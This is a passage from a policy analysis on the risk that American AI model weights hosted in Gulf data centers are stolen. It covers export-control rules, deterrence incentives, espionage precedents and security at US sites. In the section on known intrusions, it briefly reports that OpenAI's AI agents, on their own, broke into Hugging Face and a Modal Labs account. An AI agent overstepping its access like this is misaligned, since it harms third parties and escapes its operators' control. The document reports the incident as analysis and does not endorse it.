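The rule also set conditions for data centers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) mentions new security requirements for storing advanced chips. A cloud company could get approval to ship chips abroad without a license for each shipment, but its sites had to meet the US government's standard for sensitive cloud systems and accept visits from American officials. An approved American company could put no more than 7 percent of its AI computing in any one country outside the group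 of allies. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave companies 120 days to comply with most of the rule and a year for three of the data center paragraphs, according to its notice (2025). It evidently didn't expect existing sites to meet those three quickly.

An export control can't stop thieves, because they won't apply for a license, but it can require a model's owner to protect the weights before sending them anywhere, as this rule would have done. American inspectors with a right to visit would also have helped guard against a host government. But the standard for cloud systems wasn't designed for a site where the local police might be the attackers, and the 7 percent cap only limited the number of chips, while a single server is enough to expose a model.

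On May 13, 2025, two days before most of the rule took effect, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind and replace the rule. According to Steptoe, the administration argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation and harmed diplomatic relations. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress on July 14, 2026, that there will be no direct replacement.

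The old rule may still be in the regulations. When BIS changed the UAE's status in July 2026, it described the worldwide license requirement for chips as part of the regulations and said it was enforcing it only for some countries. If BIS never removed the control on weights either, a later administration might be able to revive that control simply by announcing that it would enforce it.

### The framework and the licenses of 2025

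The United States and the UAE agreed on their AI framework during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi that same week. According to the White House's summary, the UAE promised to build or finance data centers in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. It also promised to bring its national security regulations closer to America's and to prevent the diversion of American technology. It's much easier to check whether the UAE has paid for a data center than whether its regulations are close enough to America's. The official summaries don't mention model weights.

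The chips came slowly. In October, Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025) reported that the first approvals had apparently left G42 out, and that G42 insisted it had the protocols to house and own the chips safely. According to Just Security, the November licenses gave G42 and Humain enough chips for a 100-megawatt data center each, far fewer than either had wanted; Humain had hoped for 600,000 over three years. The Commerce Department reportedly approved the sales only after pressing the UAE to keep its investment promises.

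The Commerce Department also set "rigorous security and reporting requirements", but it has not published them, and US law generally keeps the details of export licenses confidential. G42 said in a release carried by AAP that its Regulated Technology Environment would govern the chips and that the framework was approved under the department's guidelines. The conditions may have included good protection for model weights, or they may have dealt only with smuggling. They also had little time to work, since only a first batch of chips, of unknown size, had reached G42 by July 2026, when the rules changed again.

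### Who can buy chips without a license

American export rules sort countries into groups. Until July 2026 the UAE was in two groups that face restrictions on goods useful for chemical and biological weapons (D:3) and missiles (D:4). A new rule, the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, moved it from both groups to A:5, which is mostly close American allies. Ata (2026) reports in *Major US boost for UAE* that the UAE is the first Arab country in A:5. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, linked the change to the UAE's growing role in Washington's strategy toward Iran.

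Joining Country Group A:5 would normally have exempted the whole country from chip license requirements. BIS kept the requirement for the UAE and exempted only the government and a short list of companies.

| Buyer in the UAE | AI chips without a license | Other sensitive goods without a license | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the Defense Ministry and armed forces | Yes | Many | None |
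| G42, including G42 Cloud Technology; Core42 | Yes | No | April 6, 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | Yes | Many | None |
| MGX, an Abu Dhabi state-backed investment company | No, but BIS intends to review its applications favorably | No | None |
| Everyone else | No | No | None |

Anthropic isn't on the list, so it would have to apply or run Claude on a listed company's machines. The exemption for government agencies doesn't extend to state-owned companies or government contractors. It's unclear whether Khazna is exempt, because the American companies' entries cover all their subsidiaries, while G42's entry names only its cloud company. Khazna may not need an exemption if it only owns the building and another company receives and uses the chips.

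The rule in the first row matters most for weight theft because it lets Emirati government agencies buy, with no time limit, the chips they would need to run a stolen model. The rule doesn't single out the intelligence services, but they presumably count as government agencies. A security service with its own servers could run a stolen model with no American operator present and no trace in G42's records.

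The rule attaches no cybersecurity, physical security or reporting conditions to the chips. Buyers of the other sensitive goods use License Exception Strategic Trade Authorization, which requires certifications, notices and records, but the chips don't need it. The general controls on dangerous uses and users in part 744 of the regulations still apply to every buyer. These controls are meant to stop uses such as weapons programs, and using a chip to run a copied model in an Emirati ministry might not violate any of them.

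One provision could improve security at the sites by letting the listed American companies use the STA license exception to bring in thermal imaging cameras and other security equipment. These operators no longer need a license to install their own cameras alongside the landlord's.

New companies can ask to join the list. The Commerce Secretary considers the company's record and ability to comply, consults the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser, and has 30 days to decide. Ordinary license applications also go to the Defense and Energy departments, which may have more specialists in protecting secrets.

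#### The old conditions

The July rule doesn't mention the conditions on earlier licenses, but a general provision in the export regulations releases sellers and foreign buyers from a license's conditions once the same goods no longer need a license. G42's conditions from November 2025 have therefore probably lapsed, even for chips it had already received. Just Security also treats the conditions on earlier shipments as gone.

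G42 may still follow the old requirements voluntarily, and it has good reasons to. Morgan Lewis notes that some Emirati companies built compliance systems to meet them, and expects those systems to shape what the US government asks of others. But the government can't punish a company for changing a voluntary policy, as it can for breaking a license condition.

#### April 6, 2027

According to BIS's introduction to the rule, if G42 and Core42 do not "become U.S. companies" by April 6, 2027, 270 days after the rule's effective date, they will have to apply to stay on the list. A note to the list is stricter and ends their exemption automatically on that date unless BIS issues a further notice. So even if both became U.S. companies in time, they would probably still need BIS to act.

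Lawyers at Morgan Lewis point out that the rule doesn't define a US company. According to Just Security, Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors will own most of G42. If those investors also chose the board and the security chief, Sheikh Tahnoun could no longer simply order the company to copy a file. Moving the headquarters to Delaware would make no difference if the same people stayed in charge. American ownership also wouldn't change who controls the guards and police in Abu Dhabi.

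The deadline applies only to new deliveries and transfers, so G42 could keep every chip that arrived before it and has a strong incentive to buy as many as it can by April. As of early December 2026, BIS doesn't seem to have announced any change to the list or the deadline.

### Did Washington give up its oversight?

Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy argued in Just Security that the US got very little in return for letting G42 buy millions of chips and host frontier models without the earlier security conditions. They also warned that protecting weights might become harder, because the US government now had less visibility, legal authority and freedom to act in the Gulf.

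Combs (2026), in *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*, reports that Talal Al Kaissi, the chief executive of Core42, expects the decision to improve security and called some of the commentary "inaccurate". Al Kaissi has also argued for a "verified" system of controls that covers cybersecurity and physical security as well as exports, according to the U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council's *U.A.E. Tech Leaders Discuss Next Phase of Bilateral AI Partnership*.

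Al Kaissi would be right to say that the United States has not freed the whole country from chip controls, since most Emirati companies still need a license. But the rule includes no verification system. If G42 has one, it comes from G42's own policies and whatever it has privately promised the two governments.

The critics are right about the text, but their phrase for what the UAE received, "near-unfettered access", fits the Emirati government better than G42, whose exemption expires. Their argument is weaker for weights than for chips, because nobody outside the governments and companies involved knows whether the old conditions protected weights at all. OpenAI and Oracle also have their own reasons to protect their models, whatever the chip license requires. The lost conditions probably matter most in data halls that G42 runs itself, and least at sites with an American operator.

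BIS could also tighten the July rule as quickly as it adopted it, since the law allowed it to act without first asking for public comment. Whether it would depends on politics. Sheikh Tahnoun has financial ties to the Trump family through a cryptocurrency company, according to Just Security. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that MGX used a digital currency issued by a Trump-affiliated company for a $2 billion investment, and that Senator Elizabeth Warren called on Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about the rule and its security risks. These ties are a reason to doubt that this administration would punish G42 harshly, though they don't show that the money influenced the rule.

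#### Who would notice a violation

BIS has an export control officer in the UAE, but in 2024 it had only about a dozen such officers worldwide, and they mostly look for smuggled goods. Detecting whether someone has copied the weights would take computer specialists with access to the operator's logs, which the July rule doesn't give BIS any right to see.

BIS also expects about 50 fewer license applications a year because of the new rule. Each application would have given officials a chance to ask about the buyer's security or add a condition. The government will still learn from customs filings how many chips arrive, so it should at least know how much computing power G42 and the Emirati agencies have bought.

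### The San Francisco Declaration

On November 15, 2026, the UAE signed a declaration with the United States and eight other countries on protecting AI supply chains. The declaration is part of the Pax Silica partnership, which started in December 2025. Combs (2026), in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, lists the other signatories as Qatar, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and the United Kingdom. More may have joined since, as Open Magazine's *India Joins US-Led Declaration to Secure AI Supply Chains Amid China Competition* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign the following week.

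The AI security declaration signed by the United States and nine other countries is not binding. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) describes it as political cooperation without a treaty's legal obligations, and says that any specific measures depend on later decisions. The governments proposed five working groups, including one on security and resilience. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) notes that the declaration does not specify how the countries will carry out their commitments.

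The San Francisco Declaration defines sensitive technology broadly enough to include model weights. According to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), the definition covers software and knowledge whose theft or illicit transfer could give hostile actors a military or intelligence advantage. The signatories also called for stronger enforcement of their own rules against "undue access, influence or control". A lab could cite the declaration when asking the Emirati authorities for help with a Chinese spy. It would be much less useful if the Emirati authorities stole the weights, because they would also be responsible for enforcing the rules.

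The security working group could still agree on practical measures, such as requiring a host country to tell the owner within a day when it catches someone stealing from a data center. This would address the risk that the UAE quietly sends a Chinese spy home, although a government with something to hide could ignore the requirement.

### Saudi Arabia and Qatar

Saudi Arabia signed a separate memorandum on AI with the United States in November 2025. The White House said the agreement would give Saudi Arabia access to American systems while protecting the technology from foreign influence. But Saudi Arabia remains outside Country Group A:5, and its companies still need licenses for advanced chips. The conditions on Humain's November 2025 license should therefore still apply to the chips it received. The US government now formally has more control over Humain than over G42, although G42 did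 much more to distance itself from Chinese suppliers.

Just Security expects Saudi Arabia and other countries in the region to ask for the same treatment as the UAE, and Morgan Lewis expects the July rule to be the template. If the United States copied the rule for Saudi Arabia without changes, Humain's conditions would probably lapse, as G42's did.

Saudi Arabia also didn't sign the San Francisco Declaration, and *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (The National, June 2026) doesn't list it among Pax Silica's members. Qatar belongs to Pax Silica and signed the declaration, but it still isn't in A:5, so Qatari buyers need licenses too. Neither country's diplomatic position is more than little evidence of how well its data centers protect weights. Qatar has made more public commitments than Saudi Arabia, but the enforceable part, the chip license, works the same way for both.

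### Chips or weights?

| Provision | Against chip diversion | Against weight theft by China | Against weight theft by the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of approved buyers, 2026 | Useful | Very little | None; it gives the host chips to run a copy |
| Part 744 controls | Useful | Very little | Very little |
| G42's customer checks, 2024 | Useful against Chinese tenants | Some | None |
| Ban on certain staff in a 2024 license | Some | Some | None |
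| License conditions, November 2025 | Probably useful | Unknown | Unknown |
| Controls on weights, 2025, not enforced | None | Useful | Some |
| G42 becoming a US company | Some | Some | Some, if the owners really control it |

Rules against diversion are based on the assumption that the buyer is trustworthy, or at least that the government can watch the buyer, and that the danger comes from a third party. They would do little to stop a host government, which can copy weights without moving any chips.

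Washington could use the April deadline to deal with this, since G42 will probably need something from BIS by then. BIS could require G42 to admit foreign auditors to the halls it runs, give them access to the original logs, and immediately report unexplained shutdowns and opened servers. It could also set a minimum level of protection for any American model on G42's machines. BIS has less leverage over Emirati government agencies, whose exemption has no expiry date, and an auditor at G42 wouldn't see what those agencies run on their own chips.

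## Would a Gulf government risk its relations with Washington?

A Gulf government that can copy model weights still has to decide whether the copy is worth the trouble it could cause with the United States. In its simplest form, theft pays if

*p* × *G* > *q* × *C*

- *p* is the chance that the operation produces a working copy.
- *G* is the gain, meaning what the copy is worth beyond anything the government could get lawfully.
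- *q* is the chance that Washington finds out and can tell who did it, including after a failed attempt.
- *C* is the penalty, meaning the cost of what Washington would actually do, which may be much less than what it could do.

Suppose a government gives itself a 50 percent chance of success and values a stolen copy of the weights at $2 billion. Suppose it also sees a 20 percent chance of exposure and expects a penalty of $20 billion if exposed, two thirds of the planned cost of Stargate UAE. Under these assumptions, the expected gain is $1 billion and the expected loss is $4 billion, so theft would leave the government $3 billion worse off on average. The table changes one assumption at a time.

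| Assumption | Expected gain | Expected loss | Does theft pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | $1 billion | $4 billion | No |
| Success is certain | $2 billion | $4 billion | No |
| The copy is worth $10 billion | $5 billion | $4 billion | Yes |
| The chance of exposure is 4 percent | $1 billion | $0.8 billion | Yes |
| The penalty is $2 billion | $1 billion | $0.4 billion | Yes |

With these numbers, the theft wouldn't be worthwhile even if it were certain to succeed. The host's control over the building therefore matters mainly because it makes a theft easier to hide. The penalty is the hardest number to estimate, and theft becomes worthwhile once the government expects a penalty of less than $5 billion.

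### What the government can get lawfully

A Gulf government can already buy most of what a frontier model can do. The Atlantic Council's *American AI leadership can open a new chapter for Middle East integration* describes a regional version of ChatGPT that the Abu Dhabi campus will supply to the Emirati government and vital industries. A stolen copy would add almost nothing for drafting documents, writing software or answering citizens' questions, and the government would have to maintain it without the developer's help.

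Paid access comes with restrictions. Microsoft's deal with G42 reportedly bars G42 from using Microsoft's services or AI chips for surveillance, according to CSIS. G42 also needs Microsoft's permission to share the technology with other governments or militaries.

A government can use an open-weight model for work that an American company would refuse. The best open-weight models are only months behind the leading closed ones. In July 2026, G42 joined the Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia started, and G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, called frontier open models "essential" (Combs, 2026, *UAE's G42 joins Open Secure AI Alliance started by Nvidia*).

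The UAE also wants leading models of its own. Faisal Al Bannai, who founded DarkMatter and now advises the president, said in 2024 that the country was building AI platforms that "we control, we own". But people in Emirati business and technology told CSIS that the local models performed poorly and that they themselves used American ones at work.

Abu Dhabi's state-backed fund MGX owns part of the companies whose weights the emirate might steal. *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026) reports that MGX had an unrealized gain of about $20 billion on its Anthropic stake on November 19, shortly after Anthropic's stock market debut. MGX also co-led OpenAI's $122 billion funding round and joined xAI's $20 billion round.

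MGX's shares give Abu Dhabi part of what the models earn and a reason not to damage the companies, though they don't include a right to the weights. The Anthropic stake must be worth more than the $20 billion gain. If a scandal over stolen weights cut the share price by 10 percent, MGX would lose more than $2 billion, which is as much as the copy was worth in the example.

### What a stolen copy adds

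Developers replace their best models every few months, so a stolen copy soon becomes outdated. It has no extra value once an open model matches it, even if the developer's newest model is much better than both. A government that wanted to stay ahead would have to keep stealing. If each theft carried an independent 20 percent risk of exposure, five thefts would carry a 67 percent risk of at least one exposure.

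A senior G42 executive told CSIS that the United States could reasonably keep its newest chips to itself for a period such as six months. If Emirati leaders feel the same way about models, they have little reason to risk a crisis with Washington to get one a few months sooner. But G42 wanted export licenses at the time, so the executive had good reason to sound patient when talking to American researchers.

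An intelligence service would value a stolen copy most for work that the developer would refuse or notice, such as hacking, mass surveillance or searching through intercepted calls. An open model without safeguards can do some of this too, so the service would gain only the stolen model's extra ability. Even a small advantage may be enough in hacking, because a flaw that the open model misses could get the service into a rival's network, and it might keep that access for years after the stolen model is out of date.

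A stolen copy would also be insurance against a cutoff. Once ministries, banks and hospitals depend on an American model, Washington could do serious damage by ordering its developer to switch it off. Suppose a government sees a 10 percent chance of a cutoff that would cost it $10 billion, and thinks a stolen copy would prevent $2 billion more of that damage than an open model would. The copy is then worth $200 million as insurance. It would be worth much more if open models fell years behind or if relations with Washington were already failing.

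Abu Dhabi also has lawful ways to protect itself. MGX is planning up to 3 gigawatts of computing capacity in France with the French developer Mistral and the state bank Bpifrance. According to Just Security, this is a sign that the Emiratis want options outside the American and Chinese technology systems.

Sheikh Tahnoun's reported views are the strongest reason to think that $2 billion is too low. A foreign official told CSIS that the sheikh expects AI will soon be able to do any human job and will bring about an economic and military revolution. The sheikh hasn't said this in public. Somebody who believes it might pay almost anything for the right model, but would also expect next year's model to be worth far more than this year's. That expectation also makes a steady supply of American chips and models more valuable, and theft would put that supply at risk.

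### What each side could lose

| Tie | What the Gulf state could lose | What the United States could lose |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | New deliveries, spare parts and software updates | Tens of billions of dollars in sales |
| Arms | Aircraft parts and missile interceptors | Orders, and influence over Gulf armed forces |
| Defense | Protection against Iran | Bases such as Al Dhafra in the UAE and Al Udeid in Qatar |
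| Investment | Access to American companies; control of assets that Washington could freeze | Money for AI labs and for data centers at home |

Withholding chips is probably Washington's most useful threat. Lawfare points out that only the United States can supply high-end AI chips at scale, because export controls on chipmaking tools limit what Chinese companies can make. One Emirati strategist told CSIS that by working with the United States, "we put all our eggs in one basket." Saudi Arabia needs the chips too. In November 2025, Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman floated buying $50 billion worth, according to *Can Trump's AI diplomacy succeed or is it doomed to fail* (Leber, 2025).

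Microsoft executives argued to CSIS that the cost of switching cloud systems would tie the UAE even more tightly to American technology. CSIS was skeptical, since a company as rich as G42 can hire engineers to make the switch, and G42 already tries to make its software work on chips from several makers. But G42 can't switch if China can't supply enough chips.

Withdrawing military protection would hurt the Gulf states most, but Washington is unlikely to do it over stolen model weights. If the UAE ran out of interceptors during the war with Iran, American troops at Al Dhafra would be in danger too. In June 2026 the State Department's Jacob Helberg praised the UAE's "courage", according to The National (2026). The July export rule was a reward for the UAE's aid in the war, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access to AI chips*. Washington would find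 it awkward to announce that the UAE had stolen from an American company.

Financial ties make the Gulf states and the United States depend on each other. Al Majalla's *The AI alliance rewriting Washington’s Gulf strategy* cites an Emirati plan to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. That is $140 billion a year, roughly a quarter of the UAE's annual output, so the real total will probably be much lower. Even a tenth of the planned amount would give many American companies a reason to argue against harsh penalties on the UAE.

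If OpenAI found that its weights had leaked in Abu Dhabi, reporting the theft would mean accusing the partner that built the data center and a government whose fund had helped finance it. OpenAI would also have to tell its other customers and investors about the leak. It might well fix the problem quietly instead, and if Washington never learned of the theft, it couldn't punish anyone for it.

### What Washington did after earlier spying

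When a partner has spied on the United States, Washington has usually punished the people it could reach and spared the government behind them.

| Case | What happened to individuals | What happened to the partner government |
|---|---|---|
| UAE, Project Raven | Three Americans paid penalties and lost their clearances | No public penalty; "major defense partner" in 2024 |
| Saudi Arabia, Twitter | One went to prison; two stayed out of reach | No public penalty; "major non-NATO ally" in 2025 |
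| Israel, Jonathan Pollard | Pollard spent 30 years in prison | No lasting cut in aid; "major non-NATO ally" in 1987 |

SecurityWeek's *3 Former US Officials Charged in UAE Hacking Scheme* reports that the Justice Department called its agreement with the three Project Raven managers the first of its kind. According to George Mason University, they paid between $335,000 and $750,000 each and can never hold a security clearance again. Congress later restricted former intelligence staff from working for foreign governments, which made it harder for Abu Dhabi to hire Americans but didn't punish anyone there. In December 2021 a group of Democrats in Congress asked the Biden administration to sanction DarkMatter, but it doesn't seem to have done so.

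Saudi Arabia faced only limited American penalties after its agents killed Jamal Khashoggi, a Saudi journalist who lived in the United States, at its consulate in Istanbul in October 2018. Washington imposed sanctions on 17 Saudis the following month. In 2019 President Trump used his veto to save Saudi and Emirati weapons deals that Congress had voted to block (Roston, 2019, *Why the CIA doesn't spy on the UAE*). In 2021 American intelligence agencies published their assessment that the crown prince had approved an operation to capture or kill Khashoggi, but President Biden did not impose sanctions on him. When the crown prince visited the White House in November 2025, Trump named the kingdom a major non-NATO ally, and the Commerce Department approved chips for Humain that same week.

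Pollard was a civilian analyst for the US Navy who gave Israel large numbers of secret documents in 1984 and 1985. The FBI arrested him outside the Israeli embassy in Washington, and a judge sentenced him to life in prison. Israel apologized, called the operation unauthorized and dissolved the unit that had run it. American aid continued at around $3 billion a year, but the affair damaged trust between the two countries' intelligence services, and successive US presidents refused Israeli requests to free Pollard early.

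The closest precedent for a US partner stealing a commercial product comes from France. Pierre Marion, who headed French foreign intelligence in the early 1980s, later acknowledged setting up a program to spy on American companies. The alliance survived, and Washington imposed no major public penalty.

Washington has been much tougher about Gulf ties to China. The Biden administration stopped chip exports to the Gulf in late 2023, and G42 then dropped its Chinese suppliers. Talks on selling F-35 fighters to the UAE stalled in 2021, partly because of American worries about Huawei equipment. In both cases the United States withheld something the UAE wanted and hadn't yet received, which is easier than punishing a partner afterwards but gets harder as more chips arrive.

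Washington has also responded more harshly. In November 2021, the Commerce Department put the Israeli spyware maker NSO Group on its Entity List, which cut the company off from most American technology. Washington could do the same to G42 without breaking with the UAE. G42 depends on Nvidia, so this could easily cost it more than the $5 billion at which theft stops being profitable in the example. None of the earlier cases involved a product as valuable as a frontier model, so the response to a proven theft would probably be stronger than it was after Project Raven.

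The chance of exposure depends partly on how closely American agencies watch. In 2019 three former CIA officials told Roston that the agency did not recruit informants in the Emirati government, and that it treated very few other countries this way, among them its four closest intelligence partners. The NSA did conduct electronic surveillance in the UAE. The CIA often tried to recruit Saudi officials, and when the Saudi government caught CIA officers, it quietly asked the agency to remove them.

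Jonny Gannon's later CIA mission to assess G42 also helped the Emiratis learn what Washington wanted them to change, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Secret CIA mission reportedly boosted US-UAE AI cooperation*. It isn't publicly known whether the agency now has sources in Sheikh Tahnoun's circle. Without them, it would have to rely on intercepted calls and whatever the lab noticed.

### Is dependence enough?

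Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute is among the best-known advocates of building AI data centers in the Gulf. His *Why the US should build data centers in Dubai and Riyadh* (2025) argues that the UAE and Saudi Arabia have shown a clear preference for American technology, and that turning them away would leave an opening for China. His longer report for the institute, *From Crude to Compute*, recommends treating the Gulf monarchies as trusted AI allies with faster approvals.

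Soliman's argument is about alliances and doesn't directly address theft, but it suggests a good reason not to steal. A government that stole a model would gain that one model but risk losing the access to each new generation of models and chips that a trusted partner gets. The Gulf states also want to sell AI services across Asia and Africa, and few foreign customers would give their data to a country that had stolen from its own tenant. In the UAE, Sheikh Tahnoun oversees national security as well as G42 and MGX, so he is the person best placed to order a theft and would also bear much of the loss.

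Proponents of this view have some interest in the outcome. Soliman acknowledges funding for the report from the General Catalyst Institute, the policy arm of a venture capital firm. In 2017 The Intercept reported that the UAE was giving the Middle East Institute $20 million over two years. Even so, Gulf governments do have incentives to protect their relations with Washington.

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025), in *Don't Offshore American AI to the Middle East*, make the opposing case. They write that the two countries have a "disturbing habit" of spying on American citizens, and conclude that no amount of technology or investment will make them fully trustworthy. The UAE's dependence on American weapons did not stop it from targeting Americans through Project Raven.

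The skeptics could add that weight theft is unusually easy to deny, since the host could blame Iran or China. An American president would have to act on uncertain intelligence against a wartime partner. Sheikh Tahnoun's ties to the Trump family, including a cryptocurrency stake that Just Security puts at half a billion dollars, make a harsh response even less likely. If Emirati leaders expect only a private complaint, dependence on American chips won't deter them much.

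Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy would rather reduce what a government could gain from theft. They would let American companies build some data centers in the Gulf but have them keep their largest and most advanced operations elsewhere. A developer can follow this advice without relying on any government's threats, by sending to the Gulf only models whose theft it could tolerate.

The skeptics are right that Washington's threats have been weak, but the past cases are an imperfect guide to model theft. Gulf services spied to get information they couldn't buy, such as the name behind an anonymous account or a rival ruler's emails, whereas they can buy most of what a frontier model does. The past cases are therefore stronger evidence that they would steal customers' conversations, which have no lawful substitute, than that they would steal a model. The Saudi government faced almost no consequences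 for the similar operation at Twitter.

The Emirati leadership will probably not order the theft of model weights while its relations with Washington are good and it keeps receiving chips. The chance that it does so in the next five years is perhaps 5 to 10 percent. Saudi Arabia has taken bigger risks with Washington, but it has weaker cyber capabilities and fewer frontier models on its territory.

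Either government is much more likely to prepare for a theft than to carry one out. A security service could recruit a technician and learn how the site works without copying anything. The penalty for being caught at that stage would be small, and the government would be ready to steal the weights if it decided it had nothing left to lose in its relations with Washington.

### Rogue officials, new rulers and broken alliances

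An official acting alone has different incentives from the state. A security officer who sells a copy of the weights to China keeps the money, while the country loses the chips. The officer would risk a long prison sentence or worse, which probably deters most people in states with such powerful security services. A leak becomes more likely if the state itself makes a copy, because everyone who handles it can leak it.

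Governments also find it convenient to blame rogue officials. Israel said the officials behind the Pollard operation had exceeded their authority. Yet it promoted the air force officer who had helped recruit Pollard, and the head of the unit responsible later ran a large state-owned company. Saudi Arabia called Khashoggi's killing a rogue operation. Washington could accept the same explanation for stolen weights, especially if it wanted to avoid a quarrel.

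A change of ruler could weaken the UAE's incentives to protect its relations with Washington. Those incentives are strong partly because one man oversees both the security services and the AI investments. If a succession struggle put the two under different princes, the one in charge of spying might care much less about G42's chip supply. In Saudi Arabia, King Salman is 90, but the crown prince already runs the country, so the succession itself should change little.

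Alliances in the region can also break quickly. Saudi Arabia and the UAE cut ties with Qatar, a fellow member of the Gulf Cooperation Council, in June 2017 and closed their borders to it. Iran is a worse precedent. It received 79 F-14 fighters from the United States before the 1979 revolution, and the new government kept some of them flying for decades without American support. A copied model would be easier to keep using because it needs no spare parts.

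A data center may operate for 15 years or more, and deterrence has to work for that whole period. If the chance of a serious break with Washington is 2 percent a year, the chance of at least one over 15 years is 26 percent. After such a break, Washington could no longer deter theft by threatening to stop chip deliveries, because they would have stopped already, and a copy of the weights would be most valuable as insurance.

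The break could also start in Washington. Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy warned in Just Security that the July export rule might not survive a change of leadership in Washington. Emirati officials had already complained to CSIS that American rules kept changing. If they came to expect a new president to cut off the chips anyway, they would have less reason to behave well in the meantime.

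A lab can prepare for this by deciding which events would make it delete its weights from the Gulf, such as the expulsion of American staff or the end of military cooperation. It would have to act while it still controlled the machines. But deleting the weights would also cut off service to every ministry that relied on it, and the risk of such a cutoff gives the host a reason to copy the weights beforehand.

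## How much risk the location adds compared with a US site

A lab that stays out of Abu Dhabi will probably put its weights in Texas or Virginia instead. If spies can already steal them there, moving a copy to the Gulf may not add much risk.

### The Gladstone report

The harshest public account of security at American sites is *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), from Gladstone AI, a consultancy that advises the US government. Harris and Harris interviewed more than 100 people over a year, including lab researchers, data center executives and former intelligence officers. In November 2024, they and former special forces operators toured a data center that housed AI clusters for a large cloud company. They conclude that Chinese intelligence has "almost certainly" penetrated every leading American lab.

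Harris and Harris's findings at the data center mostly concern sabotage. One operator thought that an attack costing less than $20,000 could disable a key part of the site, and the site's security lead said repairs would take at least six months. Their claims about hardware are more relevant to theft. They say that most transformer substations contain Chinese-made components that could hide back doors. The Taiwanese company ASPEED makes 70 percent of the chips for baseboard management controllers, so they assume that China is already trying to get into ASPEED, but they don't describe a case in which China succeeded.

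A senior researcher said that well over half of the researchers at leading labs were born abroad and that many were Chinese nationals. Former officials said Beijing pressures these nationals through their families, starting with a relative's career or health care and going as far as prison. A former OpenAI researcher described two flaws in the company's systems. One gave access to the weights of its most valuable model, and the other would have let any employee copy weights out undetected. The researcher said managers knew about the flaws and left them unfixed for months.

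In *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, Perrigo writes that OpenAI told TIME the claims "appear outdated". The Gladstone team told TIME that someone had attacked a top US company's AI data center and stolen intellectual property, but didn't name the company or say what the thief took.

Nearly all of these sources are anonymous, the published version is heavily redacted, and the team describes only one data center visit. The claim about Chinese penetration is the judgment of experienced people, not a documented case. Harris and Harris also expect Beijing to pass what it steals to its leading AI companies. If those companies had the weights of Claude or GPT, they would have had little reason to run the huge distillation campaigns that eSecurity Planet describes. SecurityBrief UK's *Google warns of AI model theft & state-backed misuse* (2026) reports that Google's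 security researchers had not seen the hacking groups usually linked to states attack frontier models directly. Google can only report the attacks it notices, but its finding and the distillation campaigns both suggest that China doesn't routinely have the newest American weights.

Even Harris and Harris think location matters. They write that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, must be "built by, secured in, and controlled from America".

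### Known intrusions at US AI companies

| When | Company | Who got in | What they got |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | Google | An engineer, Linwei Ding | More than 2,000 pages of trade secrets |
| 2023 | OpenAI | An outside hacker | Staff messages about the company's technology |
| 2025 | xAI | A researcher, according to xAI | Secrets about its Grok model |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | A group of outsiders | Use of a restricted model, Mythos |
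| May 2026 | OpenAI | Malware in a common software library | Some login credentials |
| July 2026 | Hugging Face and Modal Labs | OpenAI's own AI agents | Access to Hugging Face's systems and a Modal account |

No public evidence shows that any of these intruders took a frontier model's weights. Insiders were involved in three of the six cases, if xAI's account is right.

The US Department of Justice says Ding copied files to a personal cloud account for about a year. The files described the hardware and software that Google's data centers use to train large models, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Such know-how is harder to guard than weights. The xAI researcher sold about $7 million of company stock three days before quitting. xAI alleges in its own lawsuit that the researcher admitted the theft in writing, according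 to Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025).

The Mythos case involved a private chat group, one of whose members worked for an Anthropic contractor. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* that the group used details from an earlier leak at another company to guess where the model was online. Anthropic said it had no evidence that its core systems were affected, according to The Next Web. The group could use the model but didn't have a copy of it.

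OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) says malware reached two employees' computers, which hadn't yet received new settings that would have blocked it, but the company found no sign that the attackers had taken any intellectual property. Two months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without anyone telling them to, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says its technology, on its own, carried out "unprecedented" hack*. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agent breached a second company, executive confirms*, reports that an agent also broke into Modal Labs, a cloud company. An AI agent with access to a lab's systems is a new kind of insider, and the risk would be as great in Texas as in Abu Dhabi.

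### What the lab gains at home

These cases show that American labs can be breached, but most of the same weaknesses would exist at a site in the Gulf. A server in Abu Dhabi has the same kind of controller chip and runs the same software as one in Texas, and the same engineers in California administer it. The Gulf site would add the risk that the host state itself steals the weights.

In the United States, the government is normally on the lab's side. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) lists ways it could help a developer, including sharing intelligence about threats, helping to vet staff, and providing teams to test the developer's defenses. Much of this help isn't yet available. Mitch and colleagues rate security as low under a system that relies on voluntary cooperation, and Harris and Harris complain that labs don't get regular warnings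 from the intelligence agencies.

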